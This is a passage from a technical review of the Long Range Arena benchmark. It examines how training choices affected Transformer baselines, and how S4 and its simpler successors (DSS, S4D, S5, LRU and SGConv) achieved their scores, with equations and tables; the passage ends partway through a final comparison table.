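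The extra three points in Zhu and colleagues' result came from an accidental change to the warm-up, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises gradually to its full value. According to the appendix to *Long-Short Transformer*, the team used 8,000 warm-up steps on Retrieval instead of the 800 in *Nyströmformer*, and this improved every model they evaluated. They trained for 30,000 steps, or 6.5 passes through the training data. The earlier runs presumably lasted 30,000 steps too, since the team describes the warm-up as their only departure from the *Nyströmformer* training settings.

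Zhu and colleagues also tested their own model in JAX, the framework used for the original benchmark, to compare it with the 2020 scores. Its Retrieval accuracy was 66.67% in JAX, against 81.95% for their best configuration in PyTorch. On Text, the JAX version scored higher, at 76.64% against 68.40%. The two implementations may have differed in several settings, but these differences of 15 and 8 points for a single architecture are larger than most of the differences between architectures in the 2020 table.

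The choice of baseline can make a new model look much better than it is. The largest Luna model scores 79.56% on Retrieval, which is 22 points above the 2020 Transformer but only 0.42 above the Transformer that the Luna team trained for 20,000 steps. Its lead on the five-task average shrinks from 7.6 points to 2.7. To its credit, the team reported both Transformers' results and added an average that excludes Retrieval. That average is 53.62% for the 2020 Transformer, which is easy to confuse with its six-task average of 53.66%.

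With the scores from *Luna* and 50% for Path-X, the Transformer's six-task average rises from 53.66% to 57.7%, which reduces its gap with S4's 80.48% from about 27 points to 23. Undertraining on Retrieval therefore accounts for about four points of the gap. None of the three papers improved the Transformer's scores on ListOps, Text, Image or Pathfinder by nearly as much as its Retrieval score, so most of the gap must have other causes.

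### Performer and the luck of the seed

The Performer's score on ListOps shows how a training problem can be mistaken for a property of an architecture. Tay and colleagues reported 18.01% for the Performer, about half the Transformer's score, and 16.13% for the Linear Transformer, which is built on a similar idea. They suggested that models of this kind might be less suited to hierarchical data.

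*Nyströmformer* reports nearly the same figure for Performer, 18.80%. Zhu and colleagues averaged four runs with different random starting weights and reported 32.78%, with a standard deviation of 9.4 points, compared with 0.4 for the ordinary Transformer. Three runs near 37.5% and one stuck near 19%, for example, would give a spread that wide. The low score in 2020 may have come from runs that got stuck.

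### Eight variants with and without pretraining

In *Simple Local Attentions Remain Competitive for Long-Context Tasks* (2022), Xiong, Oğuz and colleagues at Meta AI examined whether LRA scores indicate how models perform in ordinary use. They first ran eight efficient variants on ListOps, Text and Retrieval, training two-layer models until they converged. They called the LRA's limit on training steps arbitrary and noted that others had greatly improved Retrieval scores just by training longer.

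In Xiong and colleagues' runs, the differences between models almost disappeared, with average accuracy over the three tasks ranging from 59.3% to 61.7%. Performer scored 37.1% on ListOps, the same as the Transformers of 2021, which weakens the idea that it cannot handle hierarchy. Local attention averaged 61.6%, the highest of the five kinds of attention that Tay and colleagues had also tested. In their earlier results on the same three tasks, it had ranked last of the five, with an average of 40.7%.

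Tay and colleagues had tested local attention with blocks that did not overlap. If their classification token had to stay within its block, it could read only the beginning of the input, however long the model trained. Xiong and colleagues used overlapping windows and added a global token that could attend to the entire sequence. They also gave a global token to Reformer and to Sinkhorn, a variant that learns which blocks to pair up. Some of the levelling may therefore come from the global token rather than from tuning.

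In the second part of the study, Xiong and colleagues put the eight kinds of attention into a much larger Transformer and pretrained each version from scratch to fill in hidden words, mostly in long documents such as books and news articles. Each version trained for 100,000 steps on about a million tokens per step, or roughly 100 billion tokens in all, with similar memory budgets. The team then fine-tuned the models on labelled examples for three tasks: answering trivia questions from documents (TriviaQA), finding the document that contains an answer, and recognising extremely partisan news articles (Hyperpartisan).

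In the table, perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the hidden words, so lower is better. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. The other columns run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Attention | LRA, three tasks | Perplexity | TriviaQA (F1) | Document retrieval | Hyperpartisan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blockwise local window | 61.4 | 3.39 | 72.9 | 85.0 | 95.0 |
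| Sliding local window | 61.6 | 3.47 | 70.7 | 83.2 | 95.3 |
| Long-Short | 61.7 | 3.36 | 71.4 | 84.5 | 91.5 |
| Reformer | 60.3 | 3.63 | 67.5 | 83.6 | 92.2 |
| Sinkhorn | 60.6 | 4.03 | 68.5 | 80.9 | 95.0 |
| Linformer | 59.3 | 4.14 | 65.2 | 80.3 | 88.7 |
| Nyström | 61.7 | 3.79 | 57.3 | 83.1 | 89.5 |
| Performer | 61.0 | 5.58 | 31.9 | 66.8 | 94.9 |

The LRA scores predicted these results poorly. Performer trailed blockwise local attention by 0.4 points on the LRA and by 41 points on TriviaQA. Nyström attention tied for the best LRA average and came second to last on TriviaQA. No variant clearly improved on a plain local window. Long-Short attention had a slightly lower perplexity, but it also contains a local window, and it did no better than blockwise attention on the three tasks.

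Linformer and Performer get through more text in a given time than slower models, so matching the number of steps might seem to put them at a disadvantage. Xiong and colleagues therefore also compared these two with blockwise attention at equal training time. Blockwise attention still had the lowest training perplexity, at 4.04 against 4.31 for Linformer and 6.36 for Performer.

The tasks outside the LRA also needed little long-range information, so these results don't show that local windows are good at long-range tasks. Xiong and colleagues removed the overlap between blocks and doubled the block size so that each token still attended to as many others. Perplexity got slightly worse, but the scores on all three tasks improved a little. They then removed the global tokens too, so the model could use only the first block of 256 tokens for document retrieval. It still scored 85.4, as well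 as the full model. They point out that the relevant passage tends to come near the beginning of a Wikipedia page.

On TriviaQA, removing the global tokens did lower the score, from 73.2 to 61.0. Those tokens held the question, so without them most of the document's tokens could not attend to it. Increasing the block size from 64 to 256 tokens raised the score from 68.9 to 73.2, but going to 512 raised it only to 73.5. Xiong and colleagues included neither full softmax attention nor a state-space model, so their results rank the efficient variants but do not show how much any of them loses by not attending to everything.

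## The first structured state-space results, 2021 to 2022

No Transformer of 2020 or 2021 scored above 50% on Path-X. In November 2021 Gu and colleagues reported 88.10% with S4, which also outscored every model they compared it with on the other five tasks. They credited these results to a state matrix that keeps a compressed record of all the input so far. Much of their paper explains how to compute with this matrix efficiently.

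### From a continuous signal to a recurrence

An SSM multiplies its hidden state by a fixed matrix at each token. S4 doesn't learn this matrix directly, but derives it from a continuous system,

$$x'(t) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t), \qquad y(t) = C\,x(t),$$

where u(t) is an input signal, x(t) is the hidden state and x'(t) is the state's rate of change. The tokens count as samples of the signal, taken at intervals of Δ, the step size. A standard approximation called the bilinear method turns the system into a recurrence:

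$$x_k = \bar A x_{k-1} + \bar B u_k, \qquad \bar A = \left(I - \tfrac{\Delta}{2}A\right)^{-1}\left(I + \tfrac{\Delta}{2}A\right), \qquad \bar B = \left(I - \tfrac{\Delta}{2}A\right)^{-1}\Delta B.$$

The kernel's weight at distance j is then $C\bar A^j\bar B$.

The bytes of a film review are not samples of a continuous signal, so it isn't obvious what their step size should be. Gu, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *How to Train Your HiPPO*, point out that A and B affect the recurrence only through their products with Δ. The step size therefore just sets how fast the state changes from one token to the next. If the state is a single number and A is −1, an input's weight falls to about 37% after 1/Δ tokens:

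| Δ | $\bar A$ | Tokens until the weight falls to 37% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.905 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 10,000 |

S4 draws a separate step size Δ for each channel, usually between 0.001 and 0.1, and adjusts it in training. The channels therefore start with memories of roughly 10 to 1,000 tokens.

### What the HiPPO matrix stores

The matrix A comes from earlier work on memory. In *HiPPO*, Gu, Dao and colleagues (2020) summarised an ever-growing signal with only N numbers by fitting a polynomial of degree below N to the signal's history and storing its N coefficients. The best fit depends on how much weight each past moment gets. The version that S4 builds on weights every moment since the start equally.

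With N = 1, the polynomial is a constant, and the best constant is the average of all inputs so far. The model can update this average without going back to the old inputs:

$$c_{k+1} = \left(1-\tfrac{1}{k}\right)c_k + \tfrac{1}{k}\,u_k.$$

Additional coefficients record the overall trend, the curvature and finer details. Gu, Dao and colleagues proved that all the coefficients together follow the rule $x'(t) = \frac{1}{t}\left(A\,x(t) + B\,u(t)\right)$, with $B_n = \sqrt{2n+1}$. The matrix A in this rule is the HiPPO matrix. Counting rows and columns from zero, its diagonal entry in row n is $-(n+1)$, every entry above the diagonal is zero, and the entries below the diagonal are

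$$A_{nk} = -\sqrt{2n+1}\,\sqrt{2k+1}.$$

S4 starts training from this matrix but drops the factor 1/t, because a rule that changes over time would not give a convolution. This changes what the state stores. For N = 1, the simplest discrete version of the new rule is

$$c_{k+1} = (1-\Delta)\,c_k + \Delta\,u_k,$$

so every input loses a fraction Δ of its weight at each step, and recent inputs count for more than old ones.

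When S4 appeared, nobody had shown that the HiPPO matrix still had a mathematical meaning without the factor 1/t. In 2022, Gu, Johnson and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on S4, wrote that S4's long-range mechanism "remains unexplained". They proved that the state still holds the coefficients of a best fit to the whole history, but the weight of each past moment now decays exponentially with its distance from the present. In one demonstration, they reconstructed a signal of 10,000 steps from 64 numbers, very accurately for the recent past and less accurately further back.

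### Computing the kernel

Each kernel weight contains a power of $\bar A$. Computing these powers by multiplying by $\bar A$ once per position takes about N²L operations, or 67 million per kernel for a Path-X image and S4's state size of N = 64. The powers would be easy to compute if A were diagonal, with zeros everywhere off its main diagonal. A change of coordinates can make the HiPPO matrix diagonal, but it involves numbers as large as $2^{4N/3}$, or about 5 × 10²⁵ for N = 64, so rounding errors would ruin the result.

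Gu and colleagues solved this problem by splitting the matrix into two parts. For N = 2 the split is

$$\begin{pmatrix}-1 & 0\\ -\sqrt3 & -2\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-\tfrac12 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & -\tfrac12\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} & \tfrac32\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first matrix on the right is normal, so a length-preserving change of coordinates makes it diagonal without producing huge numbers. Its eigenvalues, $-\tfrac12 \pm \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}i$, describe a fading oscillation. The matrix subtracted from it has rank one because its second row is $\sqrt3$ times its first. The HiPPO matrix has this "normal plus low-rank" form for every N.

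The low-rank part still makes powers expensive, so the algorithm avoids them:

1. It treats the kernel weights as the coefficients of a polynomial in z, $\sum_j C\bar A^j\bar B\,z^j$. Like any geometric series, this sum has a short formula, which contains the inverse of $I - \bar A z$ in place of the separate powers. The algorithm evaluates the formula at L evenly spaced points on the unit circle in the complex plane.
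2. The Woodbury identity, a standard result in linear algebra, gives the inverse of a diagonal matrix plus a low-rank one from the inverse of the diagonal matrix alone.
3. What remains at each point is four sums of the form $\sum_n a_n/(s-\lambda_n)$, where the $\lambda_n$ are the diagonal entries and s depends on the point. Fast and numerically stable methods for such sums already existed.
4. An inverse fast Fourier transform converts the L values into the L kernel weights.

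In theory, the number of operations is proportional to N + L, apart from logarithmic factors. The software Gu and colleagues used performs about NL operations, or a million for Path-X, because it uses a simpler method that is easy to run in parallel on a graphics processor.

The table compares the resources a layer with H channels needs to process one sequence, assuming the state size is also H. Speed and memory are relative to the Transformer, for models of about 600,000 parameters.

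| | Softmax attention | S4 |
|---|---|---|
| Training operations | L²H + LH² | LH + H², apart from logarithms |
| Training memory | L² + LH | LH |
| Speed at 1,024 tokens | 1 | 1.58 |
| Speed at 4,096 tokens | 1 | 5.19 |
| Memory at 4,096 tokens | 1 | 0.091 |

The Linear Transformer was slightly faster than S4 at 4,096 tokens and used less memory. S4 stood out for its accuracy.

### Two sets of scores for S4

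In 2022, Gu and colleagues replaced S4's LRA scores in the main table of their paper with higher ones from two follow-up papers. They moved the original scores to an appendix.

| Task | Transformer, 2020 | S4, first published | S4, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 36.37 | 58.35 | 59.60 |
| Text | 64.27 | 76.02 | 86.82 |
| Retrieval | 57.46 | 87.09 | 90.90 |
| Image | 42.44 | 87.26 | 88.65 |
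| Pathfinder | 71.40 | 86.05 | 94.20 |
| Path-X | fail | 88.10 | 96.35 |
| Six-task average | 53.66 | 80.48 | 86.09 |

Gu and colleagues say the new scores come from the same model with "only minor hyperparameter changes". *On the Parameterization and Initialization of Diagonal State Space Models* (Gu, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) lists the changes, and some look more than minor. The first S4 read its input in one direction, so each position could use only earlier tokens. The revised S4 added a second kernel that runs backwards. A gated layer, in which one set of outputs scales another, replaced the linear layer that mixes the channels. The learning-rate schedule and the regularisation changed too.

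On Text, the network also grew from 4 layers of 64 channels to 6 layers of 256. The larger network and the gating together raised the number of channel-mixing weights from about 16,000 to 786,000. The learning rate was ten times as high, and training lasted 32 passes over the data instead of 20. Gu, Gupta and colleagues don't give separate Text scores for each change, so it's unclear which mattered most.

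Enlarging and retuning S4 raised its Text score by 10.8 points. Random variation can't explain this gain, as the standard deviation between the revised runs was only 0.13 points. The gain was almost as large as the first S4's 11.75-point lead over the 2020 Transformer on Text. The 2021 attempts to retrain the Transformer had gained only about a point on Text, but those teams did not rework the model as extensively as the S4 team did.

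### Where the 32 points come from

The revised S4 leads the 2020 Transformer by 32.4 points on the six-task average. Each task contributes to this lead one sixth of the difference between the two models' scores on that task. The last column uses the Transformer that the *Luna* team retrained in 2021, again counting Path-X as 50%.

| Task | Lead over the 2020 Transformer | Contribution to the average gap | Lead over the *Luna* team's Transformer |
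|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 23.2 | 3.9 | 22.5 |
| Text | 22.6 | 3.8 | 21.6 |
| Retrieval | 33.4 | 5.6 | 11.8 |
| Image | 46.2 | 7.7 | 45.7 |
| Pathfinder | 22.8 | 3.8 | 22.4 |
| Path-X | 46.4 | 7.7 | 46.4 |
| Average | 32.4 | | 28.4 |

Image and Path-X together contribute 15.4 points, almost half of the gap. With Pathfinder, the three picture tasks account for 59% of it. Retrieval ranks third in the original comparison but last in the comparison with the retrained Transformer.

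S4's 88.65% on Image nearly matches the 89.21% of the convolutional network that Tay and colleagues cite, which works from small neighbourhoods of pixels.

The LRA's version of the task may also exaggerate the Transformer's weakness. Gu and colleagues quote a score of 62.2% for an earlier Transformer on the colour version of the photographs, also read pixel by pixel. S4 scored 91.13% on that version, so the gap was 29 points instead of 46. Colour provides extra information, but it raised S4's score by only 2.5 points, so the difference between the Transformer scores probably has other causes too.

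Path-X is stronger evidence that S4 can handle long sequences. Its images have sixteen times as many pixels as those in Pathfinder, yet S4 scored about two points higher on Path-X in both sets of results. The Transformer's accuracy fell from 71.40% on Pathfinder to chance on Path-X.

### Model size and training

Gu and colleagues copied the 2020 scores. The LRA's rules allow this only for a new model of the same size, but S4's size differed from the Transformer's on every task. The table gives the number of layers × width, followed by the number of passes over the training data. For the Transformer on Image and Pathfinder, the width is that of the queries, keys and values.

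| Task | Transformer, 2020 | S4, first published | S4, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 6 × 512, 1.7 passes | 6 × 128, 50 passes | 8 × 128, 40 passes |
| Text | 6 × 512, 25.6 passes | 4 × 64, 20 passes | 6 × 256, 32 passes |
| Retrieval | 4 × 128, 1.1 passes | 6 × 256, 20 passes | 6 × 256, 20 passes |
| Image | 3 × 64, 200 passes | 6 × 512, 200 passes | 6 × 512, 200 passes |
| Pathfinder | 4 × 128, 200 passes | 6 × 256, 200 passes | 6 × 256, 200 passes |
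| Path-X | not given | 6 × 256, 100 passes | 6 × 256, 50 passes |

On Image, S4 had twice as many layers as the Transformer and was eight times as wide. On Text, the first S4 was much smaller than the Transformer. Each Transformer layer had about three million weights, while the matrix that mixed S4's channels had 4,096. S4 also trained for fewer passes over the data, but it scored 11.75 points higher. The Text result is probably the best evidence in the original comparison that the architecture itself made a difference, because neither size nor length of training can explain it.

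S4 also averaged its final vectors, whereas the Transformer used a classification token, although averaging had not helped the Transformer much on Text in 2021. Gu and colleagues trained S4 with AdamW, a variant of the Transformer's Adam optimiser, and lowered the learning rate whenever validation accuracy stopped improving. They used a smaller learning rate for the state-space parameters to keep training stable.

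Longer training could account for part of S4's lead on ListOps and Retrieval, but not on Image, where both models trained for 200 passes over the data. Gu and colleagues note that S4 beat the previous best Image score after a single pass.

Depth does not explain the Image result either. Lizaire, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs*, trained S4 with two to eight layers while keeping the number of parameters fixed. With two layers, S4 reached 85.8% on Image and 85.3% on Pathfinder. Eight layers raised Pathfinder to 96.7% but Image by only about three points. They did not reduce S4 to the Transformer's size, so these results provide little evidence about the effect of width.

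### The starting matrix

Gu and colleagues tested small SSMs on the colour photographs, starting A as a random matrix, a random diagonal matrix or the HiPPO matrix. The choice changed validation accuracy by more than 15 points, and the HiPPO matrix did best. Training A instead of keeping it fixed helped in every case, especially with the random matrices.

A random matrix in normal-plus-low-rank form also did badly, so the benefit came from HiPPO's particular values, not from the form that makes it efficient to compute. With some dropout, HiPPO stayed ahead and reached 84.27% on the test images. A small S4 can therefore do well on this kind of task, which is further evidence that S4 did not need its large size on Image.

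These experiments compare SSMs with each other, so they can't show how much of the gap to attention comes from initialisation. In an earlier SSM by some of the same researchers, replacing a random matrix with HiPPO had an even larger effect, raising accuracy on handwritten digits read pixel by pixel from 60% to 98%.

### How much memory the tasks needed

Gu, Johnson and colleagues also built S4-FouT, a variant that uses waves instead of polynomials and has kernels that stop after 2/Δ tokens. With the usual starting values of Δ, a kernel covers between 20 and 2,000 tokens. S4-FouT averaged 83.5% on the five tasks without Path-X, compared with 84.0% for the revised S4. On Text, where reviews run to 4,000 bytes, it scored 86.34%, only half a point below S4. S4's unlimited memory therefore seems to have added little on these five tasks. This doesn't prove that the tasks are local, because stacked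 layers can reach further than a single kernel and training can lengthen the kernels.

Gu, Johnson and colleagues attribute S4-FouT's failure on Path-X to its limited window. The window can't be the whole explanation, because a hybrid with half its kernels initialized exactly as in S4 also failed. Learning Path-X seems to require the right start to training as well as a long enough memory.

For the revised Path-X result, Gu, Johnson and colleagues divided the usual range of the step size Δ by ten, which gave S4 starting memories of 100 to 10,000 tokens. They chose this range because they knew how long the dependencies in the task were. When they set the smallest Δ too low, S4 could still learn the task, but not consistently. The LRA's rules forbid giving a model spatial information about the images but don't mention this kind of adjustment.

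### What the Path-X kernels look like

Gu and colleagues took kernels from an S4 model trained on Path-X and arranged their 16,384 weights in a 128 by 128 square, matching the pixel layout of the images. Kernels in the first layer covered only a few rows. Kernels in the last layer covered the whole image and combined information along full columns, with patterns of different spatial frequencies. They concluded that S4 had learned the two-dimensional layout of the images and could learn long-range dependencies.

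S4's design makes such patterns easy to form. Apart from a constant factor, an oscillating part of the state with a period of 128 tokens contributes

$$r^{\,j}\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi j}{128}\right)$$

to the kernel at distance j, where r is slightly below 1. In the square, this gives vertical stripes that fade slowly, since moving up one row adds exactly one period. A single complex eigenvalue can therefore line up a whole column of pixels, although training still has to find the right period. A Transformer with learned positional encodings has a separate vector for each of the 16,384 positions and has to learn how they relate to each other.

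The kernels show that S4 used distant pixels on Path-X, but they do not show that attention cannot. S4 may instead have done better because its inductive bias suits these tasks. Gu and colleagues emphasise that this bias is weaker than that of image models with built-in two-dimensional structure, but it is strong compared with a Transformer's. The 15-point effect of the starting matrix and the fast progress on Image fit this explanation. Gu and colleagues also wrote that S4 might not be the best model for every kind of data, as it was still slightly behind the Transformer in language modelling.

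## Simpler state-space and convolution models, 2022 to 2023

S4 combined several unusual parts: the HiPPO starting matrix, a low-rank correction, a continuous-time system, a separate state for every channel, and a kernel as long as the input. Its high scores did not show which parts mattered. Between March 2022 and March 2023, researchers published simpler models that left out one or more of these parts and still averaged 82 to 87% on the LRA. Albert Gu, the first author of the S4 paper, worked on three of these models.

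### Diagonal state matrices

S4's kernel is hard to compute because the HiPPO matrix has a low-rank part as well as a normal one. Gupta, Gu and Berant (2022), in *Diagonal State Spaces are as Effective as Structured State Spaces*, simply deleted the low-rank part. Their model, DSS, keeps only the eigenvalues $\lambda_n$ of the normal part. Its kernel weight at distance j is the real part of

$$K_j = \sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n\,\frac{e^{\lambda_n\Delta}-1}{\lambda_n}\,e^{\lambda_n\Delta j},$$

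where the $w_n$ are learned weights. Each term is a wave. The real part of $\lambda_n$ determines how fast it fades, and the imaginary part how fast it oscillates. The formula needs no matrix powers, and the code for the whole layer fits on a page.

DSS averaged 81.88%, compared with 80.48% for S4 as first published. The gain came from Text, where DSS scored 84.8% and S4 76.02%. Both models averaged about 81.3% over the other five tasks, so the low-rank correction in S4 had not been necessary. The choice of eigenvalues still seemed important, since Gupta and colleagues confirmed that random diagonal matrices work less well.

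They also tested a "no scale" variant, which lost up to four points on the first five tasks and failed Path-X. They reported an average of 65.03% for it, counting the failure as zero. Counting the failure as 50%, as they did for the Transformer, gives 73.4%.

It was not clear why DSS worked, because deleting part of the HiPPO matrix also removes its meaning as a record of the past. In June 2022 Gu and colleagues proved that the diagonal version, with B halved, produces the same kernel as the full matrix when the state is infinitely large. They also introduced S4D, whose kernel takes two lines of code:

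$$K_j = \sum_{n=1}^{N} C_n\,\bar A_n^{\,j}\,\bar B_n.$$

The basic S4D is exactly S4 with the low-rank part set to zero. This makes it a cleaner comparison with S4 than DSS, which differs from S4 in several other details. S4D averaged 84.89%, compared with 86.09% for the revised S4. Most of the difference comes from Path-X, where S4D scored 91.95% and the revised S4 scored 96.35%.

Gu and colleagues then replaced the HiPPO eigenvalues with evenly spaced ones, $\lambda_n = -\tfrac12 + i\pi n$. This version, S4D-Lin, averaged 84.07% on the five tasks other than Path-X, compared with 84.03% for S4, so the exact HiPPO values made no visible difference on those tasks. S4D-Lin failed Path-X, but a version with a different simple formula for the frequencies scored 92.80% on it.

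### One state for all channels

S4 and its diagonal versions run a separate recurrence on every channel. On Path-X, S4 had 256 channels with 64 numbers each, or 16,384 numbers of state per layer. S5 replaces these with a single recurrence,

$$x_k = \bar\Lambda x_{k-1} + \bar B u_k, \qquad y_k = C x_k,$$

in which $u_k$ is the vector of all channels at position k and $\bar\Lambda$ is diagonal. The state for Path-X has 256 numbers.

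S5 also does without the kernel and the Fourier transform. It computes the recurrence with a parallel scan, which relies on the fact that two successive steps can be merged into one. If the first step turns x into $a_1x+b_1$ and the second turns x into $a_2x+b_2$, then together they turn x into

$$a_2a_1x + (a_2b_1+b_2).$$

A processor can merge all neighbouring pairs of steps at once, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. For a Path-X image, this produces the final state in 14 rounds instead of 16,384 successive steps. A second pass computes the intermediate states.

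*Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* reports an average of 87.46% for S5 and 98.58% on Path-X. It also reports results for a version with S4's layer sizes, one shared state of 64 numbers and a single step size Δ. This version scored 96.59% on Path-X, so that task does not require a separate state for each channel. On Image it scored 82.01%, more than six points below S4. Giving each of the 64 numbers its own step size raised the Image score to 85.04%.

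S5 kept the continuous-time system and the HiPPO eigenvalues, and ablations tested the model without them. In the "direct" rows of the table, the model learned the recurrence directly instead of deriving it from a continuous-time system and a step size.

| Recurrence | Starting matrix | ListOps | Text | Path-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Random | 41.50 | 81.09 | fail |
| Direct | Random antisymmetric | 49.10 | 86.42 | fail |
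| Direct | HiPPO, normal part | 58.15 | 61.93 | fail |
| Continuous | Random | 58.50 | 69.03 | fail |
| Continuous | Random antisymmetric | 59.35 | 82.83 | fail |
| Continuous | HiPPO, normal part | 62.15 | 89.31 | 98.58 |

Only the two parts together solved Path-X, and the S5 team concluded that both probably explained S5's advantage over earlier linear recurrent networks. But the table covers only a few of the possible starting matrices. When the team tried the evenly spaced eigenvalues of S4D-Lin in S5, one run reached 96.79% on Path-X and the others did no better than guessing, so a failure on this task can also result from chance in training.

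### A recurrent network without the continuous-time system

In *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences*, Orvieto, Smith and colleagues (2023) started instead with an ordinary recurrent network. They put it into a six-layer version of S4's surrounding architecture and changed it step by step until it matched the SSMs. The result is the Linear Recurrent Unit (LRU). The table gives its average accuracy over three runs. For the image task, they used colour photographs instead of greyscale ones.

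| Recurrence | Colour images | ListOps | Text | Retrieval | Pathfinder | Path-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (tanh) | 69.9 | 43.9 | 87.2 | 88.9 | fail | fail |
| Linear | 72.2 | 50.4 | 89.1 | 89.1 | fail | fail |
| Complex diagonal matrix | 86.5 | 58.8 | 87.4 | 87.8 | fail | fail |
| Separate magnitude and angle | 85.4 | 60.5 | 86.5 | 89.4 | 65.4 | fail |
| Magnitude kept below 1 | 87.2 | 59.4 | 87.6 | 89.1 | 93.5 | fail |
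| Adjusted starting magnitudes | 88.1 | 59.4 | 89.4 | 90.1 | 94.4 | fail |
| Scaled input (LRU) | 89.0 | 60.2 | 89.4 | 89.9 | 95.1 | 94.2 |

In the first row, an ordinary recurrent network with no HiPPO matrix or linear recurrence roughly matched S4 on Text and Retrieval. These two tasks contribute 9.3 of the 32.4 points by which the revised S4 leads the 2020 Transformer. S4's mathematics therefore cannot explain that part of the lead, which must come from something the two recurrent models share, such as the surrounding network, the training recipe or the processing of tokens in order.

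The form of the recurrence matters more on the other tasks. Removing the tanh function from $x_k = \tanh(Ax_{k-1}+Bu_k)$, which makes the recurrence linear, raised ListOps accuracy by 6.5 points. Replacing the random matrix $A$ with a complex diagonal one added 14 points on the colour images, although the eigenvalues of both matrices started with the same distribution. Orvieto and colleagues had introduced the diagonal matrix for speed and were surprised that it improved accuracy.

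The finished LRU follows the rule

$$x_k = \Lambda x_{k-1} + \gamma \odot (Bu_k), \qquad \lambda_n = \exp(-e^{\nu_n}+i\theta_n),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Because $e^{\nu_n}$ is always positive, each eigenvalue's magnitude $|\lambda_n|$ stays below 1 however training changes $\nu_n$. This keeps the state from growing without limit. The angle $\theta_n$ determines how fast that part of the state oscillates. Learning magnitude and angle separately, and keeping the magnitude below 1, took Pathfinder from chance to 93.5%.

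For a long memory, the eigenvalues must start close to the unit circle, where the magnitude is 1. As Somvanshi and colleagues point out for SSMs in general, this slows the fading of the training signal over long distances but does not stop it. It also creates a new problem. If the inputs are random with variance 1, the average squared size of one entry of the state approaches

$$1+|\lambda|^2+|\lambda|^4+\dots = \frac{1}{1-|\lambda|^2}.$$

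This is about 5 for $|\lambda| = 0.9$ and about 5,000 for $|\lambda| = 0.9999$, where the entry is typically about 70 times as large as its input. The factor γ starts at $\sqrt{1-|\lambda|^2}$, which exactly cancels the growth, and training can then adjust γ.

On Path-X, Orvieto and colleagues initialised the magnitudes between 0.999 and 0.9999. The model did no better than chance on its training images without γ. Adding γ let it begin to fit them, but test accuracy stayed at chance. Restricting the initial angles to between 0 and π/10, instead of using the full circle, also failed without γ, but the model generalised when they did both.

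An eigenvalue with angle θ contributes a wave that repeats every 2π/θ tokens. When the angles are spread over the full circle, nine tenths of the waves repeat within 20 tokens, so most of the state captures fine local patterns, even if it retains them for a long time. Limiting the angles to π/10 makes every wave take at least 20 tokens to repeat. This change affects only the starting values, and the model could already fit its training images without it, so it acts as an inductive bias.

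S4's step size has the same effects as these adjustments. With Δ = 0.001 and the evenly spaced eigenvalues of S4D-Lin, the magnitudes start at about 0.9995, and for 128 eigenvalues the angles stay below about π/8. The continuous-time formula also multiplies the input by roughly Δ, which keeps the state from growing too large. *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* also stresses that the eigenvalues of the final recurrence depend strongly on the step size.

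In further tests on S4-type models, Orvieto and colleagues replaced the exact input multiplier with Δ, and accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy also did not fall when they used independent parameters for the recurrence and the input instead of one shared Δ. They concluded that HiPPO was not the main source of S4's success. The S5 team's failures on Path-X without HiPPO fit this explanation if their random matrices lacked a suitable combination of magnitudes, angles and input scale.

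### Kernels built from shorter pieces

Li, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Convolutional Models Great on Long Sequence Modeling?*, dropped the recurrence altogether. They argued that S4's kernel works well for two reasons: its number of parameters grows more slowly than the sequence, and its weights shrink with distance. Their model, SGConv, builds both properties directly into a convolution kernel. It joins together pieces of increasing length,

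$$K = \frac{1}{Z}\,[k_0, k_1, \dots, k_{M-1}], \qquad k_i = \alpha^i\,\mathrm{Upsample}(w_i).$$

Each $w_i$ is a list of d learned numbers. Upsampling stretches this list to the length of its piece by interpolating between the numbers. The first two pieces have length d, and each later piece is twice as long as the one before. The factor α, usually ½, shrinks the values in later pieces, and Z sets the overall magnitude of the kernel at the start of training.

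A kernel of eight weights with d = 2 needs three pieces:

| Piece | Learned numbers | After stretching | Factor | Kernel weights before dividing by Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k_0$ | 4, 2 | 4, 2 | 1 | 4, 2 |
| $k_1$ | −2, 4 | −2, 4 | ½ | −1, 2 |
| $k_2$ | 4, −2 | 4, 2, 0, −2 | ¼ | 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 |

The full kernel is 4, 2, −1, 2, 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5. Individual weights can rise or change sign, but their magnitudes generally shrink with distance, and distant weights vary more smoothly. Six learned numbers produce these eight weights. The reduction grows with length because doubling the sequence length adds only one piece. For Path-X, Li and colleagues used d = 64, which gives nine pieces and 576 learned numbers per channel instead of 16,384.

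SGConv averaged 87.17%, about a point above the revised S4, and scored 97.83% on Path-X. It has no hidden state, eigenvalues or HiPPO matrix, so a model doesn't need any of them to solve every LRA task that S4 solves.

Li and colleagues tested the decay only on Text, by multiplying the kernel weight at position p by $1/p^t$ and varying t from 0 (no decay) to 2. They found decay crucial for good accuracy, and more important than the choice of d. On Path-X they gave different channels values of α between 1 and ⅓, so some channels had no built-in decay, and they initialized the kernels as cosine waves. These changes added only about a point over the standard version, so the fixed decay was not an obstacle even on the longest task.

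The evidence that a model needs few parameters is weaker. *Simple Long Convolutions for Sequence Modeling* (Fu, Epstein and colleagues, 2023) matched S4 on the LRA with plain convolutions whose kernels are as long as the input and simply regularised. Having few parameters may therefore be just one way to prevent overfitting, which *MRConv* (Cunningham, Giannone and colleagues) also treats as a central difficulty in training long kernels.

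### Small differences between the models

The table collects the scores that each team published for its own model. S4D is the version with HiPPO eigenvalues.

| Task | S4, revised | DSS | S4D | S5 | SGConv | LRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 59.60 | 60.6 | 60.47 | 62.15 | 61.45 | 60.2 |
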